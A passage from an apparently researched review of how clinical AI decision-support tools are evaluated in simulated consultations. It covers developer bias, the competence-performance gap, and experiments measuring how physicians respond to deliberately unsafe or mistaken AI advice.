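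*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Researchers told some of the 2,254 participants what the study was meant to show. This changed what people believed about the hypothesis but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. These participants were alone at their computers. The physicians' situation was somewhere between that and answering with a developer's assistant beside them. Their exit questionnaire was anonymous, but they filled it in at the centre, in groups of no more than six, after more than an hour with the research team.

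The physicians criticised the tool, which is further evidence that they had no strong wish to please. Politeness may have raised the ratings, but it is unlikely to explain all of the approval.

High expectations can also change the experience itself, so that a participant's rating is honest but inflated. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told 100 people that an AI would adapt the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, although there was no AI. After finishing the puzzles, participants still rated their performance higher with the supposed AI, even though they made about as many errors as without it.

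Other experiments have also found effects on performance. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) found that people typed better and reported a better experience when they believed they were evaluating a keyboard based on research. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), participants responded faster and performed better with a fake AI even after researchers had told them to expect poor performance.

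The newest of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), had a different result. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets with an ordinary mouse, which the researchers described as AI-assisted in two of three rounds. The students expected to do better in those rounds, but their speed, their accuracy and their ratings of usability and workload afterwards did not differ significantly between rounds. The sample was too small to detect a slight effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that an AI label always inflates ratings.

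One possible reason for the difference is that a student using a mouse can see at once whether the cursor lands on the target. Physicians using Aifred received no feedback on its predictions, so nothing in the session could correct an expectation that the opening talk had raised too high.

Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with a sham version, as drug trials compare a medicine with a placebo. A simulation centre is one of the few places where researchers could do this with a treatment tool. They could give half of the physicians meaningless percentages, which would be hard to justify with real patients, and see how much those physicians still approved of the tool.

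Paying participants is a smaller worry. It may make their answers a little more generous, but it also attracts physicians who are not enthusiastic enough about AI to give up two and a half hours unpaid.

The questionnaires are a bigger limitation. The team wrote its own because the tool was new, which let it ask about features that standard questionnaires do not cover. But the answers have nothing to be compared with. Nobody knows how many of the same physicians would have agreed that a printed copy of the guidelines was useful in making treatment decisions. Adding an established questionnaire, such as the System Usability Scale that von Felten and colleagues used, would have allowed at least a rough comparison with other products.

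To offset the weaknesses of self-report, the team combined the physicians' answers with the views of the actors and observers. This works well for things all three groups could see, such as which way the laptop was facing, but it doesn't help with the accuracy of the probabilities, which none of them could judge. Two assistants coded the material independently, which guards against one careless coder, but both worked for the same company. Without recordings, nobody outside the team can check what the interview notes left out.

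### When developers test their own tools

Reviews of controlled trials give some idea of how much it matters who runs an evaluation. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) examined 100 trials of decision tools and counted a trial as a success if at least half of the outcomes it measured improved significantly. In 72 of the 100 trials, the tool's developers were among the authors. Of the trials with a developer as an author, 74% succeeded in improving clinicians' performance, compared with 28% of the others.

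Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, found the same pattern in 162 randomised trials. After adjustment for several other features of the tools, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were 4.35 times as high when developers evaluated their own system (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 11.44). If 40% of outsiders' trials succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean about 74% of developers' trials did. The two reviews share three authors and probably many trials, so their findings are only partly independent.

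The pattern does not prove that developers distort their results. Roshanov and colleagues note that people with a financial or professional interest may be less likely to publish failures and more likely to overstate successes. But they add that developers know best how their system works and how to fit it into clinical decisions, and may be more motivated to design a trial that can detect a benefit.

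Even if this innocent explanation is right, other users will get worse results than the developers did. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of AI for detecting fungal infections, describes developer-run tests as showing a system at its "expert-user ceiling". Developers are unusually skilled at preparing the samples, running the software and interpreting its output, so they avoid errors that reappear when ordinary clinicians take over. Aifred's study partly avoided this problem because physicians from outside the company operated the tool. However, they had individual teaching from an assistant and completed patient questionnaires, neither of which a busy clinic could count on.

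Aifred Health followed normal practice in running its own study. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* identified 131 studies of 36 commercial AI products for analysing images of the eye. Only 50 of the studies (38%) were independent of the manufacturer, and only 29 included a calculation of how many cases were needed.

Garg's and Roshanov's teams reviewed trials that had control groups and measured what clinicians did or what happened to patients. If developers' involvement goes with better results even in such trials, readers should be at least as cautious about opinions that a developer's staff have collected without a control group. But readers can't use either review to work out how far to scale down Aifred's 60%.

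### What twenty participants can find

Twenty physicians are a much better sample for finding faults than for ruling out rare harm, though the calculation is the same. If a fault affects a fraction p of physicians, the chance that at least one of n physicians runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 20 physicians, the chance is more than 99% for a fault that affects one in four, about 88% for one in ten, and only 18% for one in a hundred. It reaches 95% for faults that affect 13.9% of physicians. That threshold is too high to give much assurance of safety, but it should be low enough for a developer looking for the worst problems with a screen.

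Experience with ordinary software fits this fairly well. In *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003), 60 people tested a program, and smaller groups were then drawn at random from the 60. Some groups of five had found 99% of the problems identified by all 60, but others had found only 55%. Every group of ten had found at least 80%, and every group of 20 at least 95%. The 60 may have missed some problems, so the true coverage was probably lower. A tool with many screens and several kinds of user may need more testers than a simple program.

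The US Food and Drug Administration expects the final usability tests of a medical device to include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. Aifred's 20 physicians would meet that minimum if counted as one group, but not as two, since nine were in family medicine and 11 in psychiatry. The shortfall matters less for an early test, which developers can repeat after improving the product.

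The team described the main purpose of its first analysis as identifying significant problems in the consultation and refining the training for later clinical studies. The sessions succeeded by that standard. The team found, for example, that the training needed to be longer and that turning the screen towards the patient seemed to help.

Findings like these do not depend on a precise estimate of how many physicians they apply to. One physician seems to have taken a high percentage as a reason to prescribe a drug at all, which is enough to establish that the screen can be misread. The developers do not need to know whether 3% or 30% of physicians would make the same mistake before they add a note explaining that the percentages only compare drugs with one another.

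## How closely simulated consultations match real practice

A physician who misreads a screen in front of an actor could easily misread it in front of a patient. It is much less certain that a physician who opens a program for three actors in a row would open it for the twentieth patient of the day. Medical educators, who also use actors to examine doctors, faced this problem long before AI tools existed. They distinguish competence, what a doctor can do, from performance, what the same doctor does in daily practice. A watched session in a simulation centre shows competence more directly than performance.

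### The same doctors in an examination and at work

*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) measured both in the same general practitioners in the Netherlands. The doctors agreed to let actors visit their practices unannounced. At least a year later, the actors came during normal surgery hours, posing as ordinary patients with a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder or diabetes that needed a check-up. The doctors detected none of the actors in 156 visits. Five months afterwards, 34 of the doctors went to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors, in mock consulting rooms. The researchers recorded these consultations and told the doctors to do their best, with no time pressure.

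In both settings, the actors noted what the doctor did. Dutch national standards divided the possible actions into obligatory, intermediate (not essential but harmless) and superfluous ones.

| Average per doctor, four cases together | In practice | In the examination |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Intermediate actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
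| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors did 49% more in the examination and took 44% longer. Fewer than half of the 27 extra actions were obligatory, and the number of superfluous ones more than doubled. Physicians testing a decision tool may react similarly, because knowing that the session is about the tool gives them a reason to open it even when the case does not require it.

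The total number of actions in the examination also did not predict which doctors did most at work (the correlation was −0.04). Rethans and colleagues then divided the share of each doctor's actions that were obligatory by the length of the consultation. This measure correlated at 0.45 between the two settings, and they concluded that competence does predict performance once efficiency and time are included. But the share alone correlated at only 0.08, and time alone at 0.49. The 0.45 may therefore mainly reflect that some doctors are quicker than others in both settings.

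With 34 doctors, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.04 runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, so a modest relationship remains possible. The researchers also warn that four cases per doctor are too few to generalise from, and only 31% of the doctors they invited agreed to take part. Unlike in real practice, the doctors in the examination were under observation and had no time limit. Aifred's consultations were limited to ten minutes, but the physicians still knew that someone was watching.

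### Written cases, actors and records

Physicians can also work through a case in writing, which is much cheaper than hiring actors. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) tested whether the two methods give similar results. Actors visited 20 physicians at two US veterans' medical centres unannounced, and the physicians also answered written versions of the same eight cases. They met 76.2% of the quality criteria with the actors and 71.0% in writing, while their medical records of the visits showed only 65.6%. A news release from the University of California, San Francisco, *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004), describes a larger study of 116 physicians at four sites, covering four conditions including depression. The figures in that study were 73% with actors, 68% in writing and 63% in medical records.

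Unlike the Dutch doctors, these physicians scored slightly lower in the artificial setting than at work. Perhaps they felt less pressure to perform well on a computer than in front of an examiner. The low figures for records show that everyday practice is hard to measure too, since a physician may ask about suicidal thoughts without writing the question down.

John Peabody, who led the larger study, told UCSF that written cases are a very precise way to find an individual doctor's strengths and weaknesses. The averages alone cannot establish this, because two group averages can differ by only five points even if the physicians who did best on paper were among the worst in the clinic.

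In some places, what providers say they would do differs greatly, on average, from what they do. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes studies in China and Delhi in which actors presenting typical tuberculosis symptoms visited healthcare providers. Some weeks later, researchers asked the same providers what they would do for a hypothetical patient with identical symptoms. In China, the share who chose a chest X-ray or sputum test was 47 percentage points higher for the hypothetical patient than for the actor. In Delhi, the gap in correct management was 62 points. The providers also gave the actors more unnecessary drugs than they said they would give the hypothetical patient.

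Researchers call this the "know-do gap". It might arise partly because real tests, unlike hypothetical ones, take up patients' time and money. The providers evidently knew what to do, but their answers were a poor guide to their behaviour. The American results are more reassuring, but a developer cannot assume that physicians' choices in a mock consultation will match their choices at work as closely.

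### Simulation scores and workplace results

The best evidence for simulation is a meta-analysis of 33 studies (1,203 participants) that compared health professionals' scores in simulations with measurements from their workplaces. Most of the studies included doctors in training. Simulation scores correlated at 0.51 with how clinicians behaved with patients (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.62) and at 0.44 with measures of time. The correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.24, but only five studies examined it, and the confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.47 includes zero.

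A correlation of 0.51 is useful because it means simulation scores account for about a quarter of the variation in behaviour at work. The researchers nevertheless concluded only that some well-tested instruments may replace workplace assessment for selected procedural skills. Many of the studies offered no evidence beyond the correlation that their scores measured the right thing. Only 13 had checked whether the parts of a score were consistent with one another, and only one had examined the consequences of using the scores. Three instruments had large correlations and other favourable, though incomplete, evidence.

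The emphasis on procedures may help explain why these results are much better than the Dutch ones. A trainee who cannot guide a needle accurately will struggle with both a model and a patient, but a general practitioner who leaves out a question usually knows how to ask it and may have skipped it because other patients were waiting.

The correlations in all 33 studies concern clinicians' skills, not software. Even a perfect correlation would not answer a developer's main question, which is how often physicians will use a tool at work, because correlations compare people with one another. If every physician used the tool three times as often in a simulation as at work, the correlation between the two rates would be 1, but a forecast based on the simulation would be three times the real rate.

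There is similarly little evidence on whether teaching by simulation improves patient outcomes. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* reviews the research and finds mainly small, single-site studies with short follow-up.

### How much realism a question needs

Lamé and Dixon-Woods (2020), in *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety*, argue that researchers should choose how realistic a simulation is to suit its purpose. For example, trainees can use a piece of chicken breast to practise guiding a needle into a blood vessel with ultrasound. It reproduces the effect of ultrasound better than an expensive mannequin does, even though it looks nothing like a person. Short videos of patients were realistic enough for a study of when general practitioners decide to investigate suspected lung cancer, because they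 contained the information the doctors needed.

By this standard, a laptop and a competent actor are probably enough to test whether physicians can explain a remission probability to a patient. *Developing and testing the usability, acceptability, and future implementation*, a study of a tool for primary care, cites earlier work in which researchers learned more about usefulness in real practice from sessions with simulated patients than from asking clinicians to think aloud at a screen.

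Too little realism can change a result. Lamé and Dixon-Woods describe a test of new drug labels in a mock medicine room, where nurses prepared drugs faster with the new labels but made about as many errors as before. In an earlier experiment on a computer screen, the same labelling system had reduced errors. The medicine room test had no control group, so it is not conclusive either. But a hospital that had seen only the screen experiment would have expected a safety benefit that might not exist.

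They advise cautiously generalising the existence and direction of an effect from a simulation to practice, but not its size. If physicians choose better drugs with a tool than without it in a well-designed simulation, they may well do so in a clinic, though perhaps by a different margin. This advice assumes that the study makes such a comparison, and the Aifred sessions did not.

Defenders of laboratory research point out that people also behave differently when observed in field studies. They are right that not every clinic study records natural behaviour. But this objection applies less to studies that use unannounced actors posing as patients, and hardly at all to computer logs of how often physicians open a program.

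### What clinicians experience as real

Few researchers have asked practising clinicians which parts of a simulation seem real to them. In *Exploring realism in high-fidelity ambulance simulation*, Kauppi, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 Swedish ambulance clinicians in pairs, right after they had treated an actor playing a breathless patient while a second actor played a bystander. The crews had a fully equipped ambulance and went through a whole mission, which began with the emergency call and ended with a telephone handover to a hospital.

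The actors did the most to make the simulation realistic. One clinician could see from a distance that the patient was struggling to breathe, and several preferred the actors to mannequins. The crews tolerated unfamiliar bags and fake medicine bottles fairly well. Missing steps troubled them more, especially the drive to the scene, when they would usually prepare themselves and feel the pressure build. The patient was less ill than such patients often are, and the usual sense of urgency was missing.

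Some crew members felt watched and thought they talked more and worked more slowly than usual. Others had attended training simulations that grew steadily harder, so they kept expecting a complication that never came. Physicians trying a decision tool might likewise suspect a planted error and check the tool's advice more carefully than they would in normal practice.

Kauppi and colleagues suggest spending limited money on a complete workflow and skilled actors before perfect equipment. This is also sensible for testing decision tools, where a complete workflow would include reading the patient's notes beforehand and writing up the visit afterwards. However, the interviews show only how real the mission felt. The researchers did not compare how the crews acted in the simulation with how they act on real calls, and a clinician can find a scene convincing and still act differently than in real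 practice.

### What a single session leaves out

Lamé and Dixon-Woods note that researchers often play down interruptions in simulations to concentrate on something else, such as a medical complication, although in a hospital the two can happen together. Simulations also usually leave out competing patients, so the physician has only one person to think about and nobody else waiting.

An Australian study shows how hard it is to simulate the rest of a clinician's working day. In *Using clinical simulation to evaluate a video telehealth consultation summary application* (O'Brien, Huckvale and colleagues, 2026), seven clinicians held video consultations with actors playing patients with incurable lung cancer. The application lets the clinician type or dictate a summary during the call for the patient to keep. The researchers supplied a mock electronic record, as clinicians would have at work,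 but nobody used it. The study therefore could not show how information would pass between the record and the application, or how clinicians would feel about writing two sets of notes.

The team had planned to include scenarios with patients on their first visit, but dropped them because taking the patient's history left clinicians little time to use the application. This was a reasonable way to get more testing out of each session, but clinicians also have to take histories from new patients in real practice. The change therefore removed a situation in which they might have found the application hardest to use.

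Testing clinicians who are new to a tool can distort results in either direction. These clinicians had only watched a demonstration and practised a little, and O'Brien and colleagues expect that some of their difficulties would disappear with experience. Preparing and checking a summary typically took two to seven minutes, which might also fall with practice. But new things attract attention, and clinicians may tolerate an awkward program for an afternoon that would irritate them after a few weeks. The review of installed tools by Newton and colleagues also suggested that some problems may take months to appear.

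Habit did affect one session. A clinician who normally writes notes after the consultation felt awkward typing while the patient waited, and did not use the application at all. The other six used it, but trying it was the purpose of the sessions. At work, with no researcher to guide them, they would have to keep remembering to use it until it became routine.

Doctors spread their work over several appointments, so a single simulated session does not show all of it. The Dutch general practitioners carried out only 34% of the obligatory actions when an actor playing a patient with diabetes visited their practice, a far smaller share than for the other complaints. They explained that they would normally gather the information over several consultations. A physician treating depression may likewise want to see a patient twice before choosing a drug.

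Simulated consultations also carry no legal liability, since a prescription for an actor cannot harm anyone. Physicians might follow a tool more readily in simulation, because mistakes have no consequences, or more readily at work, because they fear having to explain why they ignored it.

### Which findings should carry over

A software fault found in a simulation should be much the same in a clinic. In *Design and implementation of electronic health record integrated clinical prediction rules (iCPR)*, the developers watched eight primary care clinicians consult with actors while using a tool for judging the risk of strep throat or pneumonia. They then reworded and reformatted its alerts, added specific risk ranges to its calculator and removed some drug orders. O'Brien and colleagues shortened their definitions of medical terms after participants found the definitions too long, and let clinicians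 resize the patient's video. In one of their sessions, the call ended before the actor had downloaded the summary, and the application then deleted it. That one case justified letting clinicians email the summary instead.

Problems with missing explanations should also carry over to real consultations. The physicians who wanted to know more about the basis for Aifred's model would presumably want the same information with a patient in the room. Repeated use may make a confusing menu less of a nuisance, but it cannot supply information that is not on the screen.

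Even so, simulation will miss some obstacles to using a tool. *Adaptive design of a clinical decision support tool* describes how a later version of the strep throat and pneumonia tool was tested with simulated cases and actors. The team then observed three clinicians in six real visits to look for barriers it had not yet identified. Six visits are far too few to measure benefit, but they take little effort and can reveal problems such as an alert that appears after the physician has already ordered the drug. Richardson, Feldstein and colleagues (2019) write in *Live Usability Testing of Two Complex Clinical Decision Support Tools* that such testing in real clinics is rare, and they blame its absence for many tools being hard to use and not widely adopted.

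How often physicians will use a tool is among the findings least likely to carry over to real practice, because in a simulation the researchers put the tool in front of them and set aside time for it. Estimates of how long the tool takes to use are not much more reliable. Physicians should get quicker with experience, but interruptions and a second set of notes should slow them down, and a simulation cannot show which effect will be larger. Long-term trust depends partly on what happens to patients after they take the recommended drug, so physicians need weeks or months of real use to form it. Aifred's developers later followed its use in clinics over 12 weeks, long enough for physicians to see some of their patients improve and others not.

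## Simulations that measure decisions when the advice is wrong

Researchers can test for overreliance by deliberately giving physicians bad advice when the patient is a mannequin, which they can't do with a real patient. They can then record what each physician prescribes as well as what the physician thinks of the tool.

### Six patients with sepsis

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, measured how 38 intensive care physicians responded to wrong advice from an AI tool in Imperial College London's simulation centre. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure often falls. Physicians treat it with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for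 an individual patient.

Each physician saw six patients, as on a ward round. The room held a mannequin to examine, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart, a handover note and a bedside nurse, played by a researcher who gave only standard replies. After assessing the patient, the physician chose an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a vasopressor, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A large screen then showed the AI's recommended doses and four kinds of explanation. The physician chose the doses again and could again ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The researchers added this question because a physician can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

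The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using an AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, in which the dose of one or both drugs was far too high or far too low. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The order varied between physicians, but the first recommendation was always safe, to give them some initial trust in the tool.

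Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They could clearly tell the two kinds apart, but about 13 unsafe recommendations would still have gone ahead, a number that a questionnaire about the tool could not have provided. This count and those below are calculated from the published percentages.

The safe recommendations that physicians stopped are harder to interpret. Physicians' initial doses for the same patient varied widely, so some physicians probably stopped a safe dose because it was far from their own. In practice, these physicians would not benefit from a tool's good advice.

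### Requests for a senior opinion

The study's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that physicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations. This also counts cases in which the physician did not stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior physician would most likely have rejected the advice. That is plausible, but even the physicians in the study with at least five years' experience in intensive care stopped only 83% of unsafe recommendations.

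Many of the requests may also have reflected ordinary caution about a difficult patient and had little to do with the AI. Physicians asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, in 57% after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice. Of the 13 or so unsafe recommendations that physicians failed to stop, about seven led to a request for help. At the 40% rate, about five would have.

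The abstract compares the 92% with the 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Including them for safe advice too would raise the 29% to between 36% and 65%, depending on how many of the physicians who stopped the advice also asked for help.

Junior physicians asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% versus 28%). Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may be suitable for junior physicians only if the physicians can reach a senior colleague. This is a sensible precaution, and a hospital could adopt it without knowing the exact detection rate.

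The researchers also used the simulation to test pressure from a colleague. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a researcher playing the nurse tried three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had been about to stop. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of physicians who would give in is about 1.5% to 17%. A nurse whom the physician knows and trusts might be more persuasive.

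### How far the advice moved the dose

Advice can change a prescription without the physician accepting it outright. To measure this, the team used a formula from earlier research on how people take advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

Influence is 0 if the physician ignores the advice and 1 if the physician adopts it completely. In an invented example, a physician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 180 ml, and the physician settles on 120 ml. The influence is (120 − 100) / (180 − 100), or 0.25. If the AI had recommended 500 ml and the physician had settled on 200 ml, the influence would still be 0.25, but the patient would receive 100 ml an hour more than planned, instead of 20. The formula gives no answer when the physician's first choice matches the advice, because it would require dividing by zero.

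Influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the same influence means a larger change in dose when the advice is extreme. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed 19 of the same physicians and found that their initial noradrenaline doses were, on average, 0.04 away from the group's mean. The shift after unsafe advice was about twice that distance. Fluid doses shifted more after safe advice (80 ml an hour) than after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour).

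The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion. In one scenario, unsafe advice markedly affected noradrenaline doses across the whole group, but the effect was not apparent among physicians who had not asked for help.

Physicians can move part of the way towards poor advice without choosing worse treatment. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis, with advice from a real model. Five specialists had already rated every available treatment, which gave the researchers a reference answer that the Imperial study lacked. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the top-rated treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with an estimated 31.8% if they had always followed the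 model.

When the recommendation was poor, many of these physicians chose a treatment close to it, for example keeping the advised fluids but changing the vasopressor. These nearby choices were top-rated far more often than choices further away. Physicians without AI advice chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, not significantly different from the 56.3%, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped. The experiment is still a good reason to record which treatment a physician finally chooses, as well as whether the physician accepted the advice.

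### Why detection may be lower on a real ward

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how often physicians would stop dangerous advice, because their unsafe doses were so extreme. When they tried out the cases on doctors from their own research group, there was 93% agreement on which recommendations were safe. A real model may also recommend a dose that is only moderately too high, which is harder to notice and can still do harm.

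An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that errors in advice can have a large effect when they are less obvious. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggested categories from a standard reporting scale, which they believed came from an AI. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Reading a mammogram is a very different task from choosing a dose, so these percentages do not apply to sepsis, but they are a reason not to treat 83% as typical.

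The physicians at Imperial also had no time pressure and no other patients waiting. Before the session, the researchers told them that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively on new patients. This was a fair description, and it gave the physicians a reason to be wary. A hospital that has just bought a tool would probably introduce it more confidently.

The procedure may have helped physicians notice errors. They committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, which gave them something to compare it with, whereas a tool on a ward might show its recommendation first. The researchers then asked them directly whether they would stop the AI, a question physicians on a ward would have to think of themselves.

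Some features of the simulation may have made errors harder to detect. Intensive care physicians usually set a target, such as a certain blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the drugs to reach it, so they were not used to prescribing exact hourly doses. They also saw each patient only once and could not watch how the patient responded. But the extreme doses and the direct question probably made detection easier overall, so a hospital should expect its physicians to catch fewer than 83% of subtler errors.

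### Where the physicians looked

All 38 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, but the glasses produced usable data for only 19. Six of these 19 were senior, compared with just over half of the full group.

Nagendran and colleagues used fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot, as a sign of attention. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommended doses. Physicians fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised the bad doses mainly from what they already knew.

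The Imperial study is not a good test of whether explanations help users spot bad advice, as developers often hope they will. The explanations for each patient were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no clue that a particular dose was wrong. Nagendran and colleagues recognise this limitation and say that a better experiment would also vary the quality of the explanations, which would require more groups of physicians.

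After the session, physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations in general at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. These ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types of explanation. The researchers conclude that self-reports alone miss important parts of how people use explanations. In an earlier experiment with written cases, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the same group had found that such ratings were a poor guide to prescribing.

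The eye-tracking evidence for this conclusion is weak. With 19 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was about 0.6 or stronger, so it could easily have missed a moderate link between ratings and attention. Attention is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a bar chart takes less time to read than a paragraph, and a physician may keep looking at an explanation because it is confusing.

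### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested a working product that made its own mistakes, whereas the Imperial researchers had to invent their tool's mistakes. Thirteen family physicians from the Madrid health service held 20 consultations each, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant listens as physician and patient talk and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons. It also suggests questions and examinations. It runs on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and looks up information in more than 1,000 clinical guidelines.

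Physicians worked from home with a headset, and a separate GPT-4o program played the patient, following a case description that the assistant could not see. The program answered only the questions the physician asked and gave the results of simple examinations on request, but did not provide laboratory tests or scans. This allowed the team to run 260 consultations without hiring actors, but a program can't reproduce a patient's body language, pain or patchy memory very well. A later check of the transcripts found that the program had departed from its instructions in 16 consultations. Excluding these made little difference to the main result.

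For each consultation, a computer randomly determined whether the physician saw the assistant's suggestions, giving 140 consultations with the assistant and 120 without. The physician then submitted up to three diagnoses. Three other family physicians, who did not know which consultations had used the assistant, compared these with the known answer. The team therefore had a comparison group and a reference answer, neither of which was available in the Aifred sessions.

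Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after adjustment for differences between physicians and between cases. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 2.7 to 22.6 percentage points. Their first diagnosis was correct in 47.8% of consultations without the assistant and 57.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A correct diagnosis in second or third place can still guide the physician's choice of tests.

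Physicians gave the assistant an average of 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.46 for overall satisfaction, yet its main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 consultations in which they could see it (36%). The judges started work only after all the consultations were over, so the physicians probably rated the assistant without knowing how often it had been wrong. Their ratings may have been reasonable, since the cases were hard and the assistant did help overall. But a developer who had collected only the ratings would not have learned how often the main suggestion was wrong.

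### Wrong advice, displayed and hidden

In 29 of those 51 consultations (57%), the physician's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion. Some of these matches may not reflect overreliance, because misleading symptoms can lead a physician and a computer to the same mistake independently. The researchers could allow for this because the assistant also ran in the background of consultations where physicians could not see it. It was wrong in 47 of those consultations, and physicians matched the hidden wrong suggestion in 19 of them (40%). Only the difference between the two rates, 17 percentage points after adjustment, can be a result of seeing the advice.

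The difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 36.8 points, so there may have been no overreliance or a great deal of it. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size would require about 140 consultations with wrong advice in each group, nearly three times as many as the study had.

*A Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the version the team submitted to the journal in June 2026, reports the same result as statistically significant. The odds ratio for matching wrong advice was 1.94 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.41) in that version and 2.08 (0.89 to 5.19) in the published one. The estimated effect hardly changed, but the published estimate is much less certain. Its lack of statistical significance is not evidence that physicians resisted the wrong advice.

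Physicians showed little sign of being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which is another reason for concern. Their decisions matched 73 of the 89 correct suggestions they could see (82%) and 47 of the 73 that were hidden (64%). Displaying a suggestion therefore raised agreement by about 18 percentage points when it was right and about 16 when it was wrong. These figures are not adjusted for differences between cases. The assistant probably improved accuracy overall because it was right more often than wrong.

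### The cases and the comparison group

Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer, an average of 364 seconds compared with 329 without it. For a physician who sees 30 patients a day, the extra 35 seconds per patient would add up to more than 17 minutes.

Cusacovich and colleagues chose 40 cases in which a physician might easily miss the diagnosis. An assistant has more opportunity to help with these cases than with colds and sore backs. The researchers describe the study as a stress test and warn that the benefit in routine care may be smaller.

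They also divided the consultations into four groups by difficulty. The assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 percentage points in the hardest group and 31.1 in the next. It made almost no difference in the third group. In the easiest group, physicians did 7.7 points worse with it, possibly because it distracted them from an obvious diagnosis.

However, the way the researchers grouped cases could have produced some of this pattern by itself. They defined a case as difficult if physicians without the assistant often got it wrong, and there were only about three unassisted consultations per case. If all three physicians solved a case, it counted as one of the easiest, and physicians with the assistant could only do equally well or worse. The reverse was true of cases that all three got wrong. The result is therefore not a sound basis for telling physicians to switch the assistant off for easy cases,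 and the researchers, who acknowledge the problem, treat it as a hypothesis for later studies.

The study's rules also put the comparison group at a disadvantage. Physicians were not allowed to use outside diagnostic aids in either condition, but the assistant drew on clinical guidelines. In a real clinic, physicians can look up a guideline, search the internet or ask a colleague. The 12-point gain therefore measures the assistant against no help at all, and a good reference source might have provided part of that benefit. The submitted version called the comparison condition "usual care". The published version drops that description and states that the results do not show what the assistant would add to usual care.

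Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, supplied the software and is listed among the authors' affiliations. Some caution is reasonable, because the reviews by Garg's and Roshanov's teams found better results in trials that developers ran themselves. As precautions, the team did not tell the judges which diagnoses came from assisted consultations, and it published its data and statistical code. But it did not register the study in advance, which makes it harder to know which analyses it had planned before seeing the results. This matters more than usual because the finding on wrong advice was significant in one version and not in the other.

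### How often a real tool errs

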